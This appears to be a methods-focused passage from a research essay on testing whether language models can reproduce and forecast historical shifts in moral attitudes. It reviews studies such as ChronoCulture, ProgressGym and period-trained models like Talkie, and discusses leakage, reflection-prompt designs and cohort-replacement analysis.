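1. Record the exact version of the model, its release date, its stated cutoff and its standing instructions. Save every prompt and answer.
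2. Publish the rule for selecting questions, and take the wording from the base-year questionnaire. Remove any question whose answer follows from the fact that someone is asking it.
3. Turn off web search. If the model needs documents, supply a fixed set with archived copies that prove their dates.
4. Plot the model's perplexity by quarter, on general news and on texts about the issues in the test.
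5. Ask the model each question with only the country and years, and give the same prompt to a dated model that can't have seen the outcome. Report the difference in accuracy.
6. For a backtest, run an early and a late version from the same dated series. If both cutoffs fall before the outcome, the comparison can't reveal leakage, so the late version's data must run past it.
7. For a forecast of a coming wave, deposit the forecasts, baselines, scoring formula and any planned exclusions in a public archive with a time stamp, and record the check that no results were out.
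8. List the leaks that the design has not closed, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends, and state for each whether it would raise or lower the score. For most current models, the list should include preference training.

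## How well language models reproduce recorded attitude change

Today's language models have learned from text that describes decades of changing attitudes. If a model still can't reproduce the changes from before its knowledge cutoff, there is little reason to trust its forecasts of later ones. Success is less informative than failure, because the model may only have memorized the outcomes.

### Paired surveys from 72 countries

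*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 10,360 pairs of survey results. Each pair contains the answers that people in one country gave to one question in two different years. The data cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022, and the 408 questions, taken from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, range from family life to the role of government. For each year in a pair, the researchers gave the model the country, the year, the question and the answer options, and asked what percentage of people would choose each option.

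To compare two sets of percentages, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. For evenly spaced options,

distance = sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares ÷ (number of options − 1)

where a cumulative share is the proportion of people who chose an option or any option before it. The distance runs from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.10 is simply a difference of ten percentage points.

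One of the pairs concerns whether people in Bangladesh think army rule is a good way to govern the country. The survey figures below are real, but the model's figures are invented.

| Army rule is: | Survey, 1996 | Survey, 2018 | Model's prediction for 1996 | Model's prediction for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 6% | 10% |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 20% | 24% |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 30% | 28% |
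| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 44% | 38% |

The survey's cumulative shares for the first three options were 1.0%, 6.8% and 29.9% in 1996, and 13.1%, 39.0% and 61.2% in 2018. The gaps between the two years are 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points, which average 25.2 points, or a distance of 0.252. A test that scored only the most common answer would miss this change, because that answer was "very bad" in both years.

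The model's two predictions are 0.060 apart, so it captured 24% of the change. Both predictions are closer to the 2018 survey than to the 1996 one. The prediction for 2018 is 0.030 from the 2018 survey, and the prediction for 1996 is 0.084 from the 2018 survey but 0.168 from the 1996 survey. To measure direction, the researchers compute the cosine between the changes in the cumulative shares in the survey (12.1, 32.2 and 31.3) and in the model's predictions (4, 8 and 6). The cosine is 1 when the two lists are proportional and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Here it is 0.99, so the model got the direction almost exactly right.

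The real models behaved much like this one. The researchers first dropped the quarter of question-and-country combinations where a model's answer, with no year named, was furthest from every survey. Among the remaining pairs with a shift of more than 0.03, both predictions were nearer to the result from the same one of the two years in 80% to 87%, depending on the model. Each prediction was nearer to its own year's result in only 9% to 15%. In the next table, which gives the range across the six models, a prediction counts as accurate if it is within 0.10 of the survey.

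| Recorded shift | Both predictions accurate | Identical predictions for both years | Median share of the shift captured, if not identical | Median direction score, if not identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 54–80% | – | – | – |
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 44–66% | 16–56% | 0.60–0.95 | 0.21–0.50 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 23–37% | 12–46% | 0.38–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 |
| 0.20 or more | 10–20% | 10–33% | 0.26–0.40 | 0.84–0.92 |

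The fall in accuracy is partly arithmetic, because no single set of percentages can be within 0.10 of two results that are more than 0.20 apart. A model that gives the same answer for both years must therefore get at least one of them wrong. On shifts below 0.10, using the model's undated answer for both years was more accurate than using its two dated answers.

The models predicted the direction of large shifts much better than their size. They may have changed their answers by a similar, modest amount regardless of how much opinion had changed, which would mean they captured a smaller share of larger shifts. Results for stable attitudes fit that explanation, since the models predicted a noticeable change in about a third of the pairs where opinion had hardly changed.

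Naming the year helped little on average. It brought the prediction closer to the survey in 20% to 44% of cases and pushed it further away about as often. The exception was shifts of 0.20 or more, where naming the year reduced the average error for the earlier year by 0.03 to 0.05.

The results also varied by topic. On ISSP family questions that shifted by at least 0.10, the models got the direction right 94% of the time and both years right 40% of the time. On WVS questions about democracy and political engagement, they got both years right only 17% of the time and the direction right about half the time, no better than chance. When opinion on democracy was stable, they got both years right in 71% of pairs. The models could therefore estimate countries' opinions on these questions but not the direction of change. Larger shifts don't explain the weaker WVS results, because the family questions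 had the largest shifts of any ISSP topic.

This may be because attitudes to family life have mostly become more liberal, while opinion on army rule has not moved in a common direction. A model that assumes a liberal trend will therefore usually be right about family life. If so, 94% is less impressive than it looks, since a forecaster who always predicted a liberal shift might do nearly as well.

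Saha and colleagues found a similar contrast between regions. The models were about as accurate in the Middle East and North Africa as in Western countries for stable attitudes in the WVS. When attitudes shifted by at least 0.10, however, the models got both years right in 35% of Western pairs and 16% of pairs from the Middle East and North Africa.

### Forty countries on a map of values

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. They used ten World Values Survey (WVS) indicators for 40 countries over about two decades and combined the answers into positions on Inglehart and Welzel's map of values.

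When the prompt named a country but no year, the models placed the country 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. That is fairly accurate on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the center, but the survey that best matched a model's answer was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one.

The models did worse on movement. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the median share of the real movement that a model reproduced ranged from 45% for Claude to 68% for Qwen. Four other countries (Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus) had hardly moved. Their median movement was 0.097 units in the surveys and 0.113 to 0.170 in the models' answers. Four countries are too few to establish that models overstate movement where opinion is stable, but the larger set of stable pairs in *ChronoCulture* also suggests that they do.

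In most models' answers, countries also moved in roughly the right direction, but nearly every country had drifted towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the direction right without information about any particular country. Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether the models captured when each country changed. They compared each change in a model's answers about a country with the country's real change over the same years, and then over different years. Only Gemini's answers reliably matched the same years better in every version of the test.

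In six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, values had moved one way and then turned back. Testing four models on each country gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. The models turned sharply at the right point in seven of them, but covered at least half the real distance in only four. This is a serious weakness in a backtest, because turning points are where a forecaster can beat a trend line.

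### Filling gaps and forecasting

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) report far better results from a model trained on survey answers. They used 68,846 people's responses to 3,699 GSS questions from 1972 to 2021, with each response reduced to yes or no. The language model Alpaca-7B converts a question's wording into a list of numbers. A smaller network combines this list with one for the respondent and one for the survey year to estimate the probability that the person agreed. Training on the GSS adjusts the smaller network and the lists for people and years, but not Alpaca-7B.

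The study tested the model on three tasks, hiding about a tenth of the data at a time. The AUC measures how well the model ranks people who agreed above people who disagreed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | What the researchers hid | AUC | National estimates within five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | Some people's answers to a question | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| Missing years | Everyone's answers to a question in one year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
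| Questions never asked | All answers to a question, in every year | 0.701 | 17.5% |

The AUC is a poor measure of change because it reflects how well the model distinguishes between people. When Kim and Lee shuffled the lists for survey years, the AUC for missing years fell only from 0.857 to 0.849. Shuffling the lists for respondents lowered it to 0.720.

The missing-years task also mixes estimating hidden years between those the model had seen with estimating years after the last one it had seen, which Kim and Lee call forecasting. The first kind made up about two-thirds of cases and had an average error in the national estimate of 3.4 points, compared with 4.9 points for forecasting.

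Filling a gap between two readings is easier than forecasting past the last one, because the later reading shows where opinion ended up. In the GSS, a trend line through the 1988 and 2004 figures for same-sex marriage gives 37% support for 2010, nine points too low. A line from 2004 to 2018 gives 46%, which is what interviewers found. The later reading removes the need to guess the trend, and it also helps if opinion moves unpredictably. With random shifts of 1.5 points a year, the typical error five years after the last reading is 1.5 × √5, or 3.4 points. In the middle of a ten-year gap, also five years from the nearest reading, it is 1.5 × √(5 × 5 ÷ 10), or 2.4 points.

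Even in Kim and Lee's "forecasting" test, the model trains on data from the year it predicts, which a true backtest would not allow. If they hide one question from 2018, the model still trains on the same people's answers to other 2018 questions. To check whether its accuracy depended on closely related questions, they hid whole groups of questions together and removed the 50 questions most correlated with the one on same-sex marriage. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the model still had other answers from the same year. A real forecaster has no answers from the year being predicted, and this model would have no list of numbers for a future year or for that year's respondents.

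An error of 4.9 points is also large, since a typical GSS attitude takes about fourteen years to move that far. Kim and Lee compared their model with trend lines rather than with "no change". The best kind of trend line had an average error of 3.0 points across all the hidden years to which a trend line could be fitted, while the model's average error was 3.8 points on its full set. The model's advantage was on questions with only one or two other readings, where a trend line is unreliable or impossible.

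The model's reconstruction of support for same-sex marriage before the GSS began asking about it regularly follows other organizations' polls from the 1990s fairly well. This is useful to historians, but the model worked backwards from answers given between 2006 and 2018, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the rise in support.

### Better prompts and more training

Some ways of asking a model work better than others. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two methods on 84 policy questions from a large 2022 survey of Americans. GPT-4o-mini either answered as one respondent after another or estimated the percentages for a whole group directly. The direct estimates were closer to the real answers in 77% of 1,680 combinations of question and group. But both studies of change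 described above already used the direct method, and this comparison covered only one survey year, so it can't show whether the method helps models reproduce change.

Saha and colleagues also tried two other instructions with one model, asking it to estimate the results of a nationally representative survey or the answers of 100 adults. The rewording changed its predictions by 0.06 to 0.07 on average, as much as many real shifts in opinion, but the model still underestimated large changes. Both teams told the models to return only numbers. Letting a model reason about a country's history before it answers might help, since reasoning models adjusted better than others for the indirect effects of a date.

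The evidence on training is mixed. Kim and Lee lightly retrained the language model itself and gained almost nothing. Their system predicted 79% of missing answers in the 2018 GSS correctly, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. On questions the survey had never asked, GPT-4o did about as well as their system when it was given the respondent's answers to ten related questions. Survey training therefore helped most on questions the survey had already asked, which by definition exclude new moral issues. Training a model to predict the change between two surveys, as Saha and colleagues suggest, is more promising, but testers would have to hold back all data from the later years to find out whether the model had learned to forecast.

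### How a static model can have look-ahead bias

A model that hardly distinguishes 1996 from 2018 can still benefit a lot from later knowledge. Suppose a tester asks the invented model from the Bangladesh example to forecast 2018 as if it were 1996, and it gives the same figures for 2018 as before. Its error is 0.030, while a forecast of no change has an error of 0.252, so its skill is 0.88. It gets this score despite predicting hardly any change, because its similar answers for both years happen to resemble the later survey.

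In *ChronoCulture*, both predictions were closer to the later result for 41% to 45% of the shifted pairs, which could inflate a backtest score. For another 38% to 42%, both were closer to the earlier result, so the forecast would tend to look like "no change". A static model's score therefore depends partly on which questions the tester picks.

A model that does poorly on dated prompts may still have memorized the outcomes. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may store information about past change that a simple instruction naming the year doesn't bring out. Another prompt might bring it out, especially for heavily covered changes such as the rise in support for same-sex marriage.

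A tester can look for this problem by asking the model to estimate opinion at both the forecast date and the target date, without giving it the survey figure for either. If the model's estimate is far off for the forecast date but nearly right for the target date, it probably has not forecast the change.

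## Models trained only on period text, and prompts that ask for reflection

A model trained only on period text can't have memorized later survey results, provided none of that text was written after the intended cutoff date. Testers could therefore use such a model to check whether asking for a more informed and reflective view moves its answers towards what people later came to believe.

### How builders make one, and where later text gets in

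Material from after the cutoff date can enter at every step of building a period-text model. The builders collect scanned books and newspapers, convert the page images to text, discard anything dated after the cutoff, train a model from scratch on the rest, and then teach it to answer questions.

Wrong dates are a common reason that later text ends up in a period corpus. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. The model's largest source sometimes dates a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be labelled as Victorian. Some of TypewriterLM's answers described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the researchers traced both to volumes misdated this way.

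The problem is worse when books have no dates. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, set out to train a model on Chinese books composed before 1840. Liu first dated many books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. For the second attempt, Liu had a language model date most of the books from their titles and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs containing telltale later words. A search for words not used in the deletion rules still found at least four whole books from after 1840, closing notes from 1914 and 1921, and 2,741 notes by the 1924 editor of one medical classic. Modern prefaces and notes are a particular risk for moral questions because an editor may explain how later readers came to judge an old treatise.

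Modern information can also enter the training data when old pages are converted to text. According to Yakura and colleagues, newer text recognition software can insert present-day facts into an old page because it relies on language models. The builders of Talkie, the model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, used conventional recognition software for this reason. Scans can also carry modern labels. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

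The last step, chat training, is probably the riskiest for a moral backtest. A newly trained model only continues text, so to teach it to chat, builders usually have a modern model write example conversations or grade its answers. Talkie's builders used a modern model as a judge. Like the raters in preference training, such a judge could pass on present-day morals without mentioning any event after 1930. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that leaked social values would be hard to detect even in their own model.

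They tried to limit this leak by requiring the words of every example answer to come from a period text, a rule like DatedGPT's. A modern model wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people reviewed them. A version of TypewriterLM then generated questions for 287,860 more answers. But modern models still ranked and filtered the examples.

### Talkie, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM

The table compares three period-trained models. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Luo and colleagues ran the tests in the lower rows but did not include Ranke-4B, a family of models built by economic historians.

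| | Talkie | Ranke-4B | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 4 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens | 80 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens |
| Cutoff | End of 1930 | Several versions, 1913 to 1946 | 1913 |
| Easy school science questions, before chat training | 55.8% | – | 43.3% |
| Choosing the most sensible continuation of four, before chat training | 49.8% | – | 36.1% |
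| Events before the cutoff described correctly | 53.3% | – | 20.3% |
| Events after the cutoff described correctly | 0.9% | – | 0.6% |

The last two rows come from a set of questions about historical events between 1700 and 2025. Leakage looks tiny, at about nine events for Talkie and seven for TypewriterLM. But the test can detect a leak only if the model can answer questions. Before chat training, Talkie described 8.8% of the earlier events and 0.3% of the later ones. Both rates rose after chat training, perhaps because the model became better at expressing what was already in its training text. Talkie can also name the American president of 1936.

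Checking where perplexity starts to rise also has limits. Liu measured how poorly the Chinese model predicted histories of different years, relative to a modern model. This ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, but it began to climb before 1840 because the court chronicles in the training text ended in 1820. The measure therefore reflected which sources Liu had. None of the tests run on the model revealed the later material that the word search found, so a tester needs to search the training text as well as test the model.

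All three models are weak by current standards. On the continuation test, Talkie scores about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth of the parameters. Some of the weakness comes from the tests' modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in the prose and setting of an earlier century, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while GPT-2 XL's fell from 48% to 41%. Moral questions for a period-trained model should therefore use the language of its period.

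### Why prompting a modern model is not a substitute

Models trained only on period text are weaker than modern ones, so they are worth using only if a strong modern model can't write convincingly from the standpoint of, say, 1914. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. They then used a program that estimates when a text was written. Its estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for the real passages, but in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the real dates closely, although its writing was less coherent.

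Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked better. After about 2,000 period passages, the smaller GPT-4o-mini produced text whose estimated dates were almost the same as those of real passages. But the program that estimated the dates probably relied on style, so the researchers also tested content, using 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was the disease beriberi, which writers then often blamed on a fungus. For each question, expert readers saw one real passage and answers from three models, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% and GPT-4o's 10%. If the fine-tuned answers had been indistinguishable from period writing, readers would have chosen them about as often as the real passages.

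Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start. They tried only simple prompts on models that are now old, so newer models may imitate the past better. But a better imitator would still have been trained on text about later events, and a tester could easily mistake a convincing Edwardian style for an Edwardian moral outlook.

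### ProgressGym

*ProgressGym*, the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, uses this kind of fine-tuning. They present it as the first experimental framework for AI alignment that includes change over time. They trained 18 historical models, two for each of nine centuries, on 38 gigabytes of period text. They represent each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions that include moral dilemmas and items about worldview. They then compare two models by the cosine similarity of their lists of numbers.

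The benchmark has three tasks:

- **PG-Follow:** In each century, an algorithm receives the historical model's preferences and trains an AI to match them. The maximum score is 8.
- **PG-Predict:** The algorithm receives the same information, but the score gives more weight to later centuries. The maximum is 45.
- **PG-Coevolve:** The AI also influences the simulated people. At each step, the researchers train the model representing people on the next century's answers and then on the AI's answers, and compare the result with the historical sequence. An AI that holds people back scores lower. The maximum is again 45.

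Qiu and colleagues tested two kinds of algorithm. The *lifelong* kind trains the AI on the current century's preferences. The *extrapolative* kind first projects those preferences forward. For each pair of possible answers, it records +1 if the historical model prefers one and −1 if it prefers the other. The linear version then computes

projected preference = 2 × this century − last century.

If the preference changed from −1 to +1, the projection is 3, and the pair counts three times in training. If it stayed at +1, the projection is 1. The projection always has the same sign as the current preference, so this version gives recent changes more weight but can never forecast that people will change sides. The quadratic version fits a curve through three centuries and looks two centuries ahead:

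projected preference = 6 × this century − 8 × last century + 3 × the century before.

This version can forecast a change of sides, but oddly, it predicts that a settled change will reverse. If a preference went from −1 to +1 and then stayed there, the algorithm projects −5.

The table gives the scores for the first two tasks. RLHF and DPO are standard ways of training a model on preferences. Unlike DPO, RLHF first builds a separate model to score answers. The "continuing" versions build on the previous century's AI, while the "fresh" versions start over for each century.

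| Algorithm | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, continuing | 3.6 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Lifelong, fresh | 4.3 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Linear, continuing | 0.6 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| Linear, fresh | 6.2 | 6.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Quadratic, continuing | 2.6 | 6.7 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Quadratic, fresh | 6.8 | 6.6 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

Some of the RLHF scores are low because repeated training can destroy a model's ability to follow instructions, and a failed round counts as zero. The best score for prediction came from an algorithm that makes no prediction and just matches the current century, like a forecast of "no change". Extrapolation did slightly better on PG-Coevolve, where the quadratic version scored 39.0 with DPO, compared with 38.6 for the best lifelong version. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

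The scores are hard to interpret, partly because the historical models started as modern ones. When the researchers asked the 13th-century model about the relation between God and the King, its answer included "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than someone from the 13th century. The researchers had also used another modern model to clean the old texts and put them into modern English. They acknowledge that their historical models have limited ability to reflect past values, and they later trained a second set.

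The measured trend may also reflect changes in genre. In the researchers' analysis, religious content peaks in the 16th century and drops sharply after the 17th, which they link to the Reformation and the Enlightenment. But one of their main sources is a collection of early English printed books that ends around 1700, while their large collection of legal documents comes mostly from later centuries. Replacing sermons with court opinions would produce a similar drop even if faith had not weakened. The researchers accept that the changing mix of sources could bias the results. A tester could check for this by using one genre throughout, such as parliamentary debates, or by measuring whether two genres from the same century differ as much as texts from two different centuries.

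### Checking a period-trained model against old polls

Yakura and colleagues used Talkie to study people living today. In their experiment with 240 American and British adults, a session with Talkie weakened the belief that people valued morality more a century ago. The drop was 0.79 points larger, on a seven-point scale, than after a session with GPT-5.5. Their materials are also useful for a backtest because they include twelve old survey questions rewritten as unfinished sentences, which Talkie could complete with a verdict and a reason.

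Eight of the twelve questions came from early Gallup polls and four from the GSS. They cover married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, spanking, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, premarital sex, same-sex relations, women in high office, police permits for guns, and employing an openly gay teacher. Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of them. A backtest could not use this list as it stands, because the researchers introduced survivorship bias by prioritizing GSS questions on which opinion had changed most.

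The researchers had no polls from before Talkie's cutoff, so they compared its usual verdicts with the earliest polls taken after the cutoff. The verdicts agreed with the polls on five of the eight Gallup questions. Where they disagreed, the model may have misrepresented opinion in 1930, or opinion may have changed before Gallup first asked.

The researchers also set out four requirements for experiments with such models, which apply equally well to a backtest:

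1. **Historical grounding:** Report which texts the model learned from, and don't treat its answers as the beliefs of the whole population.
2. **Temporal integrity:** Check that the cutoff holds in the complete system, including its standing instructions and safety filters.
3. **Interaction specification:** Report how the prompts and answers were chosen and what was fixed in advance, since these choices can create the contrast that the study then reports.
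4. **Comparative attribution:** Report how the comparison model differs apart from its cutoff. GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in size, style and ability. Talkie's builders also released a closer match, a model of the same design and training budget that learned from modern web text.

### Designing the reflection test

The central test uses an idealizing prompt, which asks what people would conclude with fuller information and longer reflection. The tester compares the model's answers to this prompt with its ordinary answers and checks whether they move towards the later consensus. The simplest versions are unfinished sentences, because a model can complete them without chat training:

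- **Plain:** "Most people in this country hold that a married woman taking a paying job is"
- **Idealizing:** "Suppose these people had learned every relevant fact and discussed the matter carefully for a year. They would then hold that a married woman taking a paying job is"
- **Placebo:** "Suppose these people had moved to a house by the sea and talked of other things for a year. They would then hold that a married woman taking a paying job is"

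The placebo shows how far the answers move because the prompt is longer or describes an imaginary situation. It is also useful to ask the model what views people will hold a hundred years from now. If this moves the answers as far as the idealizing prompt does, the model may only be repeating the period's ideas about the future.

For each issue, the tester measures

movement = direction × (approval with the idealizing prompt − approval with the placebo)

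where approval is the share of sampled answers that approve, and direction is 1 if public approval later rose and −1 if it fell. On issues where opinion never changed, the difference should be close to zero either way. The question set has to include such issues, along with some where opinion moved against the reformers of the day.

The tester also needs many samples. Yakura and colleagues drew 25 answers per item, which was enough to find the model's usual verdict. But with 25 answers to each of two prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points when the answers are evenly split. With 1,000 answers to each, it is about 4 points. Each prompt should also have several wordings, since 1,000 answers to one sentence all reflect the quirks of its wording. More samples do not, however, increase the number of independent issues in the test. The test can compare directions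 of movement but not levels of support, because 60% of a model's answers is not the same as 60% of the public.

### A worked example, and the problem of dissenters

Any large body of period text includes writing by dissenters. In *Marriage and Morals* (1929), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for much looser rules about sex. Phrases such as "learned every relevant fact" may lead the model to imitate reform-minded intellectuals. To check for this, the tester adds a prompt that begins "Reformers hold that". In the invented results below, each figure is the percentage of 1,000 answers that approve.

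| Issue | Plain | Placebo | Idealizing | Reformers | Approval later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married women taking paid jobs | 30 | 34 | 61 | 90 | Rose |
| Interracial marriage | 8 | 10 | 37 | 60 | Rose |
| Contraception for married couples | 41 | 46 | 68 | 90 | Rose |
| Married people having affairs | 4 | 5 | 14 | 25 | No change |
| Sterilizing people considered unfit | 55 | 58 | 74 | 88 | Fell |
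| Banning the sale of alcohol | 46 | 50 | 70 | 94 | Fell |

A tester who used only the first three issues would find an average movement of 25 points towards the later consensus, or 29 points if they compared the idealizing prompt with the plain one instead of the placebo. On all five issues where opinion changed, the average falls to 8 points, because the prompt also increased approval of sterilization and the alcohol ban. Approval of affairs, which should not have moved, rose by 9 points. On every issue, the idealizing prompt moved the answers about halfway from the placebo to the reformers' position, so the model amplified the reformers' views whether or not they later won.

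The result would be more encouraging if the idealizing prompt moved answers towards the later consensus, even where that consensus went against the reformers, and moved them little on the stable issue. In the table, for example, the prompt would have lowered approval of sterilization.

The tester could also retrain the model without the reformers' writings. Underwood and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for historical research, fine-tuning models with and without a group of writers to estimate the group's influence on opinions about marriage. If the shift disappears without the reformers' writings, the model was probably drawing on their conclusions. The forecast would still have value, since a careful person in 1930 could have read Russell too. The skill lies in identifying which dissenters had the better case, so testing the model on issues where reformers lost is more informative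 than retraining it.

### Telling failure from leakage

If the idealizing prompt doesn't change the model's answers to moral questions, the model may have failed to follow the prompt. Factual questions can help check this. By 1930, Alfred Wegener had published evidence that the continents drift, which most geologists rejected, and Arthur Conan Doyle had campaigned for the belief that the living can talk to the dead. If the model can use the prompt, its answers should move towards Wegener's view but not Doyle's. If they move towards neither, the lack of movement on moral questions means little. If they move towards both, the model is amplifying dissent again.

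Movement in the right direction could still come from leaked modern values. To check, the tester should run the same sentences on the model before and after chat training. If the movement appears only afterwards, the modern judge may have caused it, but chat training may also have helped the model understand the prompt. The exact version of the model therefore matters, and it can be unclear. In one appendix of their article, Yakura and colleagues describe their Talkie as having no instruction training, but in another they call it instruction-tuned. Repeating the test on TypewriterLM, which had stricter chat training, would provide a further check.

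Since early polls are lacking, a tester could use the Ranke-4B series to compare the 1913 version's answers to the idealizing prompt with the 1946 version's answers without that prompt. Both sets of answers would reflect published writing rather than public opinion, and two world wars would have influenced the later set. But because the models come from the same family, their answers would be easier to compare with each other than with a poll.

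Neither Yakura and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues ran a test of this kind. Yakura and colleagues asked Talkie for verdicts without asking what people would conclude after reflection. Qiu and colleagues extrapolated preferences, and mention AI-assisted moral reasoning only as an alternative for others to try. Luo and colleagues suggest describing "future" events to a period-trained model to see how it reacts. On moral questions, this would give the model real information, whereas the idealizing prompt leaves it to imagine what people might learn. But the tester would have to choose which later facts to include, already knowing which ones had helped to change people's minds.

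## Separating reflective from non-reflective causes of change

Even if an idealizing prompt moved a model's answers towards the later consensus, the tester would still need to know how people had reached that consensus. Opinion can change because people learn relevant facts and weigh reasons, but also because older people die, a court makes a ruling, the economy shifts or neighbors start to disapprove. A backtest scores a correct forecast the same whatever caused the change. Someone with good population tables could do well on many questions without any insight into moral reasoning, and that score would not be evidence of what people would endorse under idealized conditions.

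### Turnover and change within cohorts

Population turnover is the easiest of these causes to measure. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a method in 1989 that splits a change in opinion into cohort replacement and change within cohorts (people born in the same year). The analyst pools the answers from all the surveys and fits

support = a + b × survey year + c × birth year.

The two parts of the change are then

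change within cohorts = b × years between the surveys

cohort replacement = c × shift in the average birth year.

Suppose support rises by 0.8 points a year among people born in the same year, and is 0.5 points higher for each later year of birth. Between two surveys 20 years apart, the average birth year rises by 14 years rather than 20, because the average adult is six years older in the second survey. Change within cohorts adds 0.8 × 20 = 16 points and cohort replacement adds 0.5 × 14 = 7, for a total of 23 points.

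*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied the method to the share of GSS respondents who said same-sex relations were "not wrong at all".

| Period | Observed change (points) | Within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
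| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The parts don't add up exactly to the observed change because straight lines fit the data imperfectly. Downey, in *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia*, used a curved model and also found that more of the change since 1987 came from people changing their minds (about 29 points) than from generational replacement (12 points). Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, consider the rise in support for same-sex marriage too fast for generational replacement alone to explain.

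Before 1991, more accepting cohorts were replacing less accepting ones, but people within each cohort were becoming less accepting, so overall acceptance hardly changed. A forecaster in 1991 could have predicted the effect of cohort replacement quite well. The reversal within cohorts, which produced most of the later change, would have been hard to predict.

The formula can't separate the effect of growing older from the effects of events and birth year, because age is survey year minus birth year. In the invented example, suppose that each year of age lowers support by 0.2 points, events raise everyone's support by 1.0 point a year, and each later birth year raises it by 0.3. The survey data would look the same, because 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

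Separating cohort replacement from change within cohorts also doesn't reliably separate non-reflective from reflective causes. Young people may have thought hard while forming their views, and older people may have changed theirs to fit in. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, the estimated effect of cohort replacement over the whole period fell by 46%. Much of the gap between generations is therefore associated with differences in characteristics such as schooling and religion, some of which affect what people know and others whom they want to please.

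### How often adults change their minds for good

The GSS usually interviews different people each time, so it can't show whether particular individuals changed their minds. A panel survey can, because it interviews the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analyzed 183 attitudes and behaviors from GSS panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. Interviewers questioned each person three times, about two years apart.

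Kiley and Vaisey reasoned that if people change for good, their second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. They fitted

expected third answer = a + k × [w × second answer + (1 − w) × first answer]

where k measures how consistent people are overall. If w is 0.5, the first two answers predict the third equally well, which suggests that people stray from a fixed view and then return to it. If w is close to 1, changes last.

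One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 switched between the first and second. If those switches were only passing moods or mistakes, about half of the switchers, or 129, would give the new answer again in the third interview. The actual number was 147. The extra 18 people, under 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change.

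Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 items. On most items, fewer than 1% of people appeared to change their minds for good in two years, and the share never exceeded 5%. But they did find lasting change on all six questions about gay rights. Support for legal marijuana was also growing, but few people changed their minds for good, so they attribute most of that growth to cohort replacement.

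Vaisey and Kiley (2021) got a stronger result with another method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They treated each question in each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. A model in which people's views stay fixed fitted 71% of the sets better, a model with lasting change fitted 16% better, and the rest were unclear. The lasting changes they could detect seemed to follow major public events. If new friends or other local influences permanently changed people's views, this happened too rarely to show up on most questions.

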